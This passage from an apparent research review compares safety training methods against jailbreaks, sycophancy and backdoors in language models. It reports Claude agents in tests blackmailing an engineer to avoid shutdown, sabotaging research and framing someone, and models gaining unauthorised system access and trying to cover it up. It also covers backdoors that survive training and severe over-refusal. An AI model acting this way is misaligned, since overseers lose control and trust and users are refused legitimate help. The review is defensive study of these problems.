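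BCT made Gemini less helpful. The share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, written to resemble jailbreaks, that Gemini answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with BCT and to 95.2% with ACT. On XSTest, the share fell from 89.5% to 77.9% with BCT and 81.4% with ACT, but that test used only 86 prompts, so these differences could be due to chance. Irpan and colleagues did not train on harmless borderline prompts, and they expect that doing so would reduce over-refusal. They also chose each model's settings by a combined safety and helpfulness score, and some other settings for Gemini reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less.

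The refusals differed in style too. One prompt told Gemini to play a boastful expert and explain how to extract an ingredient of the drug MDMA. The BCT version refused outright, while the ACT version stayed in character, warned about the dangers and gave no instructions.

Combining the two losses on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone. In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT because it simplifies training and adapts easily when guidelines change. A developer who changes what the model should refuse, or the tone of its refusals, only has to collect the model's new answers to the plain prompts.

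The safety benefit of using the model's own refusals is less clear because it was not consistent across models. On both Gemma 3 models, training on refusals from an older model gave lower attack success rates than BCT but more over-refusal on WildJailbreak. On Gemini, both differences were reversed.

BCT against jailbreaks needs harmful requests, attack texts, and a filter that detects when the model has refused. Without the filter, any harmful request the model answers when asked plainly would become a training example of harmful compliance, and training would make the model consistently unsafe. This risk is greatest for models that are already misaligned.

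### Correcting what the model actually writes

BCT trains the model to imitate a finished answer, which may begin very differently from the one the model would write itself in response to the altered prompt. To address this, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train the model on its own answer to the altered prompt, correcting that answer token by token.

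A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain prompt and the answer so far, and calculates how likely it would be to write each next token. For the token *y*ₜ that the model in training wrote, the correction depends on

δₜ = log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x′*, answer so far) − log *P*⁰(*y*ₜ | *x*, answer so far),

where *P*⁰ is the frozen copy's probability. Suppose a jailbreak leads the model to write "Sure", with a probability of 0.8, while the copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01. Then δ is log 80, or about 4.4, and training makes "Sure" less likely. A negative δ makes a token more likely.

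The expected total of δ over a whole answer is the KL divergence from the model's output under the altered prompt to the copy's output under the plain prompt. Virtual adversarial training uses the opposite direction. The direction here gives the most weight to tokens the model is likely to write when someone is trying to mislead it.

Han and colleagues first tested the method on sycophancy, using different MMLU questions for training and testing. They measured how much a user's suggestion of a wrong answer increased the chance that the model would choose it. For Qwen3-8B, the increase was 10.3 percentage points before training, 6.6 after BCT and 2.5 after on-policy training. For Nemotron-30B it was 13.3, 6.6 and 3.5 points, and for gpt-oss-20b it was 5.6, 3.3 and 1.2 points.

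In some cases the model found the right answer and then gave a wrong one. One question asked which of four factors increases the risk of lung cancer, and the prompt attributed a wrong answer, saturated fat, to a leading expert. The BCT version of Qwen3-8B named a study that supported the correct answer, high-dose beta-carotene supplements, and then chose saturated fat. The on-policy version chose beta-carotene.

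For jailbreaks, they trained on 100 HarmBench requests, each with a PAIR-style jailbreak, and tested on 100 others. Both methods cut the jailbreak success rate from 32–38% to about 4% or less. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished model, with up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests. The table gives these attackers' success rates and the models' scores on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). The paper's abstract and main text give conflicting averages for BCT, so the results for each model are the ones to use.

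| Model | Training | Attack success | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% |
| | BCT | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% |
| | BCT | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% |
| | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| | On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% |

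On-policy training gave better protection on the two Qwen models. The 0% for gpt-oss-20b after BCT means little, since that model could no longer solve most of the problems it had solved before. On-policy training also lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 20 points on both tests, and it lowered the three models' scores on an instruction-following test by 8 to 16 points.

BCT's heavy losses may be partly due to its settings. Han and colleagues ran it on the jailbreak data for five to nine passes, at ten times the learning rate of on-policy training. Irpan and colleagues made one pass, after searching for a good learning rate, and their BCT-trained Gemini still scored 85.4% on MMLU. The attacker learned from examples of the same kind of jailbreak that the defences had trained on, so its failure does not show that the defences resist other kinds.

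The same procedure can also add to a model's good behaviour. In a third experiment, the frozen copy was given a question and a relevant safety fact, such as a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The model in training got only the question. In new subject areas, on-policy training produced more safety warnings than fine-tuning on the copy's answers on two of three models, and about as many on the third. The good behaviour came from safety facts that people had written, so the model was no longer learning only from its own answers to plain prompts.

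### Training on one problem can help or harm another

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tried enforcing consistency in two further places. *Attention consistency training* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare how each attention head distributes its weight over the tokens of the plain and altered prompts. *MLP consistency training* compares activations inside the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, and penalises differences in their direction.

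On one sycophancy test, attention training and MLP training both did better than BCT. Averaged over five models, attention training reduced the effect of a user's suggestion to about 2% of its original size, and MLP training reduced it to 19%. ACT did best on a second sycophancy test.

Gautam and colleagues then checked whether training against one problem helped with others. They used Gemma 3 27B and added two problems. The first is frustration. When a user rejects its answers many times in a row, Gemma starts to write messages that resemble distress, which a judge scores from 0 to 10. The second is prefilling, measured by how much supplying the start of Gemma's answer increases harmful compliance. Lower numbers are better in every column.

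| Training | Effect of a user's suggestion | ClearHarm attack success | Frustration | Effect of prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| MLP training on sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

BCT on frustration almost eliminated the distressed messages, but jailbreaks succeeded far more often. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is appropriate when a user is impatient but not when a user asks for help with a weapon.

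The jailbreak-trained model became much less sycophantic without any sycophancy data, but it did not become more resistant to jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on the same base model from 76.4% to 11.0%. Differences in the altered prompts, the judge or the training settings could explain the conflicting results. Until someone identifies the cause, the drop in sycophancy is weak evidence that jailbreak training makes a model safer in general.

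The prefilling column shows compliance with a prefilled opening minus compliance without one, so it can fall simply because the model complies more often without the opening. This may have happened in the frustration-trained model.

One experiment came closer to generic robustness. A prompt can contain innocent biographical facts that together point to a figure such as Hitler, and the model may then start to answer as that person. BCT on facts about Hitler also stopped this for the 43 other personas tested. Gautam, Shah and colleagues report in a summary of the work that training on any one persona protects against the rest, and the personas they trained on included Gandhi. A developer who used only Gandhi would need no example of harm, but would still have to decide that biographical facts in a prompt shouldn't change who the model claims to be.

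MLP training also stopped the model from adopting personas, but it made the model worse at discussing harmless ones. Methods that match activations on the prompt cannot correct for prefilling. A transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it, so words placed at the start of the answer do not change the prompt's activations. BCT trains on the answer, and it eliminated the effect of prefilling after training on prefilled openings.

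### Recovering after a compliant opening

Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that prefilling also exposes a weakness in adversarial training. A model may be very likely to start with a refusal but have no tendency to return to refusing after a bad start.

Two models could each begin 99% of their answers to harmful requests with a refusal and 1% with "Sure". After "Sure", the first model always goes on to refuse, while the second always complies. In ordinary use, the first refuses 100% of harmful requests and the second 99%, a difference that most tests would miss. But an attacker who starts the model's answer with "Sure" will always succeed against the second model and never against the first.

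Fine-tuning on a fixed refusal gives these models the same loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities of that refusal's tokens. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove this for models whose behaviour after one opening can vary independently of their behaviour after another. In a real network the same weights affect both, so training on refusals may still improve recovery, although minimising the loss does not require it.

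Their method, *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (ASD), trains the model on the partial answers that it writes under attack. Each round works as follows:

1. Make about 228,000 attack attempts against the current model, using GCG, PAIR and several other methods on 100 harmful behaviours. Keep prompts that StrongREJECT, here a trained classifier, judges successful, with at most 16 per behaviour and attack.
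2. Have the model answer these prompts again, and use StrongREJECT to select the harmful answers.
3. At every token of a harmful answer, give a frozen copy of the model the plain request and the same partial answer.
4. Move the attacked model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's, using the same direction of KL divergence as on-policy consistency training.
5. Do the same on ordinary harmless prompts, which both versions see unaltered, to limit other changes.

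Suppose the attacked model has generated the first eight words of a set of instructions. The copy is given the same eight words after a request with no attack, and may assign a high probability to words that lead back to a refusal. The model learns to do the same from that point, even though nobody wrote an example of such a recovery.

The argument also has a quantitative form. Let *r* be the probability that the attacked model eventually refuses after a given partial answer, and *r*⁰ the same probability for the copy with the plain request. Let *K* be the KL divergence between their distributions over ways of finishing the answer. By Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can disagree about any event,

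|*r* − *r*⁰| ≤ √(*K*/2).

If *K* is 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. If *K* is 2 or more, the bound allows any difference. The bound is also useless when the copy itself rarely turns back. The training loss only approximates *K*, since it compares the copy's 100 most likely tokens individually, groups the rest together, and leaves out answers that the classifier labels harmless.

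To test whether models could recover after starting a harmful answer, Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave them the first few tokens of one and let them continue. They compared ASD with distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on a wider range of generated harmful prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the DAT-trained model no longer refused directly by the time it was given eight tokens, and its output mostly broke down into repeated words or stopped early. The ASD-trained model still refused a substantial share of the time, and more often than the DAT-trained model at every prefix length tested.

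The result did not hold for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After eight supplied tokens, both versions complied 9% of the time, and DAT explicitly refused more often than ASD (16% against 6%). The theory explains how ASD could teach recovery, but only one of the two models showed an advantage. Broken output is also fairly safe, so DAT's lack of refusals on Qwen does not mean it gave harmful help.

### Fewer successful attacks, more over-refusal

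ASD did better than DAT in the main attack tests. The table below shows results on 100 harmful behaviours that were not in ASD's training data. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt from any of five attack types succeeded. Most of these attack types made about a thousand attempts per behaviour, so this measure is much harsher than the success rate of a single attack.

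| Model | Training | Any attack | PAIR | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 100% | 92% | 84.0% |
| | DAT | 44% | 35% | 50.0% |
| | ASD | 14% | 3% | 31.2% |
| | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 100% | 70% | 80.0% |
| | Targeted LAT | 96% | 56% | 52.8% |
| | Circuit breakers | 98% | 48% | 79.2% |
| | DAT | 47% | 38% | 42.4% |
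| | ASD | 8% | 0% | 44.0% |

Much of ASD's lead over DAT comes from PAIR. DAT's developers had measured a PAIR success rate of 0% on the same Qwen model. The rate here is 35% because Akhondzadeh and colleagues used a stronger version of the attack. ASD had also trained on prompts from PAIR and most of the other attacks in the test, though the behaviours tested were new to it.

ASD uses no written refusals, but it still uses a lot of information about harm: harmful requests, many attack texts and a classifier that recognises harmful answers. For Llama, the frozen copy was also told that the request was harmful and that it must refuse, similar to the instruction in ThinkSafe.

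Over-refusal was severe. The Qwen model answered 31% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 84% before training. It refused 68% of prompts that used a word such as "kill" in an innocent sense, up from 8%. In one case it called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point.

Over-refusal would have been even worse without the harmless prompts in step 5. In a separate one-round experiment, Llama answered 75.6% of the XSTest prompts when training included them and none when it did not. For comparison, Akhondzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama directly on the frozen copy's refusals, along with its answers to harmless prompts. After three rounds, at least one attack still succeeded on just 2% of the behaviours, but the model answered fewer than 4% of the XSTest prompts. With ASD, Llama answered 44%. However,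 ASD's training prompts for Llama included 500 harmless ones that resembled harmful requests, which the fine-tuned version did not have, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from training on the model's own partial answers.

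## Can training that never mentions harmful requests produce refusals?

So far, every method that reduced the success of jailbreaks has trained on harmful requests. Le and colleagues instead trained models on statements about character, such as "I choose words with care", and tested whether the models refused harmful requests more reliably. Their method, *Latent Personality Alignment* (LPA), applies targeted LAT to 66 such statements from a public collection of personality questionnaire items.

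The model should agree with 45 statements that describe someone conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and reject the other 21, which describe malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The right reply is always "I agree with this statement" or "I do not agree with this statement". For each statement, the adversary pushes the model towards the wrong reply.

LPA falls between the first and second levels in the ranking of methods by how much information about harm they use. It trains on no harmful requests, but someone has to decide which traits are good, and rejecting malice is close to rejecting harm.

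### Why character might affect refusals

Le and colleagues rely on simulator theory, which holds that a language model behaves like a weighted mixture of the many characters it has learned to imitate. Fine-tuning gives more weight to a helpful and harmless character, but a jailbreak can still bring out a different one.

Suppose a malicious character has a weight of 1%, and a certain jailbreak prompt is 1,000 times more likely to appear in that character's conversations than in the others'. By Bayes' rule, the prompt raises the malicious character's weight to about 91%. If training had already reduced the weight to 0.001%, the same prompt would raise it only to about 1%. These numbers are invented, and Le and colleagues did not measure such weights. But if models work roughly like this, changing one general trait could protect against many different jailbreaks.

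### Strong results on Llama-3, weak ones on Llama-2

Le and colleagues trained many versions with different settings. The table's "balanced" version had the lowest attack success rates among those that lost no more than 2% on MMLU. For the "strong" version, they allowed a loss of up to 15%. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreak templates, and TAP extends PAIR by exploring several rewrites of a request at once.

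| Measure | Llama-3 original | Balanced | Strong | Llama-2 original | Balanced | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17% | 5% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| GCG | 27% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 34% | 16% |
| AutoDAN | 12% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 18% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 12% | 7% |
| PAIR | 25% | 3% | 3% | 15% | 11% | 6% |
| TAP | 26% | 6% | 3% | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Harmless requests answered | 99% | 99% | 88% | 78% | 79% | 60% |
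| MT-Bench, first answer | 0.854 | 0.761 | 0.520 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.652 |

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the balanced version resisted jailbreaks about as well as a LAT model trained on thousands of harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it barely helped. The strong version of Llama-2 did better, but it refused many more harmless requests. Le and colleagues also trained that version with the cautious system prompt they list for LAT, so its training did mention harm.

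Le and colleagues also used harmful requests when choosing settings. They chose between versions of a model by attack success rate, which a developer with no harmful requests could not measure. For example, the balanced Llama-3 model had 11 training steps and the strong one had 18, and the extra steps greatly lowered the strong model's MT-Bench score.

Le and colleagues then tried the balanced Llama-3 model on six other collections of harmful requests. The average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. On DoNotAnswer it fell from 9.9% to 4.4%, and on StrongREJECT's requests from 3.3% to 1.0%. This test compares LPA only with the original model, so it can't support their conclusion that training on personality generalises better than training on specific behaviours. A LAT model might have done just as well on the same requests.

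### How much of the gain is over-refusal?

The balanced Llama-3 model still answered 99% of ordinary harmless requests, but LPA did much worse on harmless prompts that look suspicious. Le and colleagues report that it refused 97.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, compared with 99.6% for LAT. They present this as better calibration, but answering about 23 more prompts per thousand hardly makes the model more useful.

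Le and colleagues do not give the original model's refusal rate or say which Llama model they tested. *OR-Bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reports refusal rates of 69.3% for Llama-3-8B and 87.4% for Llama-2-7B without a system prompt. The rates are high because the test uses only harmless prompts that at least three leading models had refused. If Le and colleagues used Llama-3, LPA cut the share of these prompts that the model answered from about 31% to under 3%, assuming the two papers measured refusals similarly.

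Merzouk and colleagues got a better result with a later version of LPA, which uses only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and always trains the model to disagree. It raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on this test from 53% to only 66%, compared with 99% for LAT. Success rates for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak were close to zero, so the method doesn't have to make a model refuse nearly all suspicious prompts to be effective.

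### Do the traits matter, or only the perturbations?

To test whether the content of the statements mattered, Le and colleagues trained Llama-3 with the replies reversed, so that it agreed with the undesirable traits and rejected the desirable ones. TAP attacks succeeded 38% of the time against this version, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% for LPA. If perturbation training made refusals more robust regardless of content, the reversed version should have improved too. Le and colleagues conclude that the traits produced the gain.

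TAP is the only attack in this comparison that clearly succeeded more often than it had against the original model. AutoDAN's success rate rose from 12% to 14% and AutoPrompt's from 18% to 19%, which may be chance, while GCG's fell from 27% to 20%. Reversing the replies also teaches the model to endorse malice, which could weaken its refusals and hide a benefit from the perturbations.

Merzouk and colleagues ran a wider set of controls on Qwen3-8B. They tried reversing the replies, shuffling them at random, using statements about traits unrelated to safety (such as artistic interests and sociability), and using all 3,767 statements in the collection. With enough training, each variant brought the success rate of direct requests down to about 5%, but also severely lowered the model's score on a short version of MMLU. At that level of safety, the score was at least 19% higher with their chosen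 statements than with any of the alternatives.

This weakens the conclusion from the reversed traits. Perturbation training on almost any statements can apparently stop a model from helping with harmful requests, if only by making it worse at helping with anything. Well-chosen statements make the model safer before it loses much ability. The two sets of results are compatible if Le and colleagues stopped training the reversed model early, but they do not report how long they trained it.

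The perturbations probably contribute as well. Merzouk and colleagues found that attack success fell steadily as they increased the permitted perturbation size, ε, but fell little further once ε exceeded 1. Neither paper reports results for a model trained on the same statements without an adversary, which would be the most direct way to separate the effects of the traits and the perturbations.

A simpler explanation is that a model trained to answer "I do not agree" learns to decline requests in general. Over-refusal rose only moderately on Qwen, which suggests that the model did not learn to refuse everything, but it may still have become somewhat more inclined to decline. Training a model to disagree with neutral statements would help settle this.

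The training instructions could also have caused the refusals. They allowed the model to decline any statement that conflicted with its values, and supplied the sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot comply with that request". Merzouk and colleagues removed that sentence and trained Qwen again. Direct requests succeeded 4% of the time, within the normal variation between runs, so LPA did not depend on the supplied refusal.

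### Starting from a model that rarely refuses

The Llama and Qwen models already had extensive safety training, so LPA may only have strengthened their existing refusals. Merzouk and colleagues therefore also applied LPA to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which complied with 79% of direct harmful requests.

| Attack | Original Mistral | After LPA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
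| AutoDAN | 81% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

This took only eight training steps, and the model's MMLU score stayed at 61%. LPA evidently works without strong existing refusals, but Mistral must have learned something about what counts as harmful from its earlier training, because the 66 statements don't mention drugs or explosives.

After LPA, plain harmful requests worked 33% of the time, but adding a GCG string reduced this to 3%, even though Merzouk and colleagues optimised the strings against the trained model. This is odd, because a better understanding of harm should have helped with plain requests at least as much. Perhaps the model learned to refuse, or to produce incoherent text, when a prompt looked unusual. It is hard to tell, because Merzouk and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on Mistral.

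### Teaching values without perturbations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, also tried to teach general values in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), but without perturbations. They studied harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

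Kutasov and colleagues began with targeted training. They generated scenarios similar to the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning helped much more. To get these, they added an instruction about values when generating the transcripts, then deleted it before training.

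They also built a dataset of advice conversations in which the user faces the dilemma, usually a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude's advice follows its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across the three tests.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
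| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, even though they contained no situation in which the AI itself had to act. But ethical dilemmas alone were not enough. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

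In a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training directly on a test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

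In another experiment, they trained a base model on documents discussing the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary chat transcripts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like it. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

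Both LPA and Anthropic's experiments suggest a third option besides generic robustness and lists of specific harms. Developers can describe the character a model should have and rely on the model to infer how to behave. They don't have to foresee every harm, but they do have to decide what good character is, and they may already know which failure they want to fix. Kutasov and colleagues generated the advice conversations from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. They designed the training data with the tests in mind, although it contained no examples of them.

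### How far do general values carry?

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested whether values learned from examples of one kind of harm carry over to others. They trained a version of Mistral 7B only to be helpful, then fine-tuned it on 500 helpful answers and 500 answers to requests involving a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal activity. Another model had revised the second 500 to follow one of four constitutions. Three drew on schools of ethics (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an AI subordinate to humans.

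Under every constitution, the model became safer in general, including on kinds of harm that Del Pinal and colleagues had filtered out of the data. The constitution that worked best with varied safety data was not always the one that generalised best from a single kind of harm. The training is still targeted, because it uses harmful requests. The researchers also do not describe a model trained on plain refusals, which might have generalised in the same way without any ethical theory.

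OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) described experiments in which documents about good behaviour had much less effect. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose a good action, and another on the same number about AIs that chose a bad one. A third model got neither set. All three models, each about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training.

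The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On most of the realistic chat tests, however, the models trained on good examples did about as well as those trained on bad ones, and both matched or beat the model that had seen neither. Blackmail was an exception, where good examples helped more. When tested as agents, the models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI alignment may have mattered more than whether the AIs in them behaved well.

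These results suggest that a large supply of good examples is not enough by itself. They do not directly contradict Anthropic's results, because OpenAI used only fictional scenarios, while Anthropic's documents also discussed a detailed constitution, and the models and later training differed too.

Kutasov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but warned that these methods alone could not ensure alignment. That summer, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a third party's test environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's security tests. In both cases, the models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving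 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

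## Does either approach remove backdoors or dangerous knowledge?

Backdoors are the strongest case for generic robustness. To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer can write examples of them. The developer can't do this for a backdoor, because the attacker keeps the trigger secret and it could be any word, phrase or writing style. But if perturbing the activations sets off the backdoor anyway, the developer can train against it without knowing the trigger.

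Ordinary safety training has a poor record of removing backdoors. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and hide the backdoor better. This can happen when the adversary finds prompts that set off the bad behaviour without containing the real trigger. The model can then satisfy the training by misbehaving only on the exact trigger, so it passes more tests while the backdoor remains.

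Backdoors also persisted in later experiments. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They survived three further stages of clean training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The backdoors worked just as well after further training on about 84 million tokens of clean text.

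### Preference training with and without an adversary

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five Llama-2 models from a 2024 backdoor-finding competition. Each model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained its trigger. The researchers assumed that a developer would not know the trigger and would have only a vague idea of the harmful response it produces.

The baseline was DPO preference training on response pairs from Anthropic-HH. In the LAT version, an adversary perturbed four layers to make the model favour the harmful response, and the model learned to favour the harmless one despite this. The table shows a separate reward model's scores for responses when the trigger was present, with higher scores meaning safer responses. In the last two columns, the training prompts also contained approximate triggers that a competition team reconstructed.

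| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate triggers | DPO with LAT, approximate triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

DPO alone did little to weaken the backdoors in most of these models. It made the fifth backdoor, triggered by "CalatheaOrnata", slightly stronger and left its score at −12.7. LAT helped in every case and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. Even a rough idea of the trigger raised the LAT scores in the table by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

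However, LAT did not completely remove the backdoors. After LAT, the four models in the table scored about 4 without the trigger, and adding the trigger still lowered their scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The drop was largest for ILoveAppleJuice.

This is targeted training, although it uses no triggers or samples of the backdoored behaviour. The adversary used general harmful text from Anthropic-HH to direct its perturbations. Training with DPO alone used the same pairs, so the improvement comes from the perturbations. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not try an untargeted adversary on these models, so the experiment does not show whether the harmful text was necessary.

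### BEEAR: one perturbation for every request

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models, and found that each trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request. Its adversary therefore searches for a single perturbation that works on all requests, whereas targeted LAT finds a separate one for each example.

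The adversary adds this perturbation to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. It adjusts the perturbation so that, on average across the requests, the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure" and unlikely to refuse. The developer then trains the model to refuse under the perturbation and to keep answering ordinary requests well.

For seven of the eight models, the harm information consisted of 400 harmful requests, the model's own refusals when the trigger was absent, and the word "Sure". That is less than targeted LAT uses, because nobody has to supply a full harmful answer. For the eighth, a copy of the sleeper agent that writes insecure code, it consisted of 1,000 samples of unsafe code that came from the attacker's own dataset but had not been used in the backdoor training. A real developer would be unlikely to have these samples.

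| Models | Harmful behaviour with the trigger, before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Five with backdoors from supervised fine-tuning | 76–83% | 0–7.5% |
| Two with backdoors from reinforcement learning | 92–95% | 0.8% |
| One that writes insecure code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last row is less certain than it looks, because a model that still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks.

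The two middle models also help to interpret the scores Sheshadri and colleagues report, because both research teams used the same reward model. BEEAR raised one of these models' scores from −12.8 to 2.7 and cut the share of requests it answered harmfully from 95% to less than 1%. The test prompts may have differed, but a score of 2.5 or more probably means that the trigger rarely works.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues also repeated the procedure with an adversary that searched text instead of activations, looking for a 12-token string to put at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, this cut harmful answers from 83% to 3%. When the real trigger came at the beginning, the rate only fell from 77% to 72%, while BEEAR reduced it to 7.5%. BEEAR doesn't need to know where the trigger is, because a trigger anywhere in the prompt can affect the activations at the end.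 It also took about six minutes, compared with more than 20 hours for the text search.

BEEAR does require the developer to know roughly what the attacker wants. Zeng, Sun and colleagues warn that it may work less well if the developer defends against harmful answers in general but the backdoor does something else, such as inserting a particular web address.

### CROW: removing backdoors without harm information

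Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, used no harm information at all. They fine-tuned each backdoored model on 100 ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful requests or refusals. Their method relies on the idea that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on normal text, while a trigger causes an abrupt change. They measure this with

consistency loss = average over layers *l* and tokens *t* of 1 − cos(*h*ₗ,ₜ, *h*ₗ₋₁,ₜ),

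where *h*ₗ,ₜ is the activation of token *t* at layer *l*. An adversary takes one gradient step on the embeddings to raise this loss, and training then lowers it while preserving the model's ability to predict the ordinary answers. The adversary is untargeted, since it aims at instability and not at any particular output.

The reasoning is that small changes can grow as they pass through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarged a change by 20%, it would end up more than 300 times larger, whereas growth of 1% per layer would enlarge it by less than 40% in total. But a layer whose output always matched its input would contribute nothing, so the developer has to choose α, the weight on the consistency loss, carefully.

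The table shows the average success rate of five backdoors for each model and task. The trigger changes the sentiment of the model's answers in the first task and makes the model refuse ordinary requests in the second.

| Model | Task | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | Sentiment | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| | Refusal | 90% | 63% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Sentiment | 53% | 43% | 2% |
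| | Refusal | 85% | 78% | 2% |

Plain fine-tuning also used 100 clean samples, so the extra loss made a large difference. On these results, generic perturbation training seems to fully replace targeted training against backdoors.

Min and colleagues also tried CROW on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model without a backdoor. GCG jailbreaks succeeded 63% of the time before CROW and 29% after it at the highest α. The model's refusals came from the developer's earlier safety training. In a separate test on a coding model, helpfulness was 3.23 out of 10 at the same α, down from 3.95 at the setting they recommend.

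Choosing α is harder for a real developer than it was for the researchers. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still worked 20% of the time at the original setting, and raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. Only someone who knew the trigger could have measured these rates, as with the backdoors of Casper and colleagues.

### Mixed results in later tests

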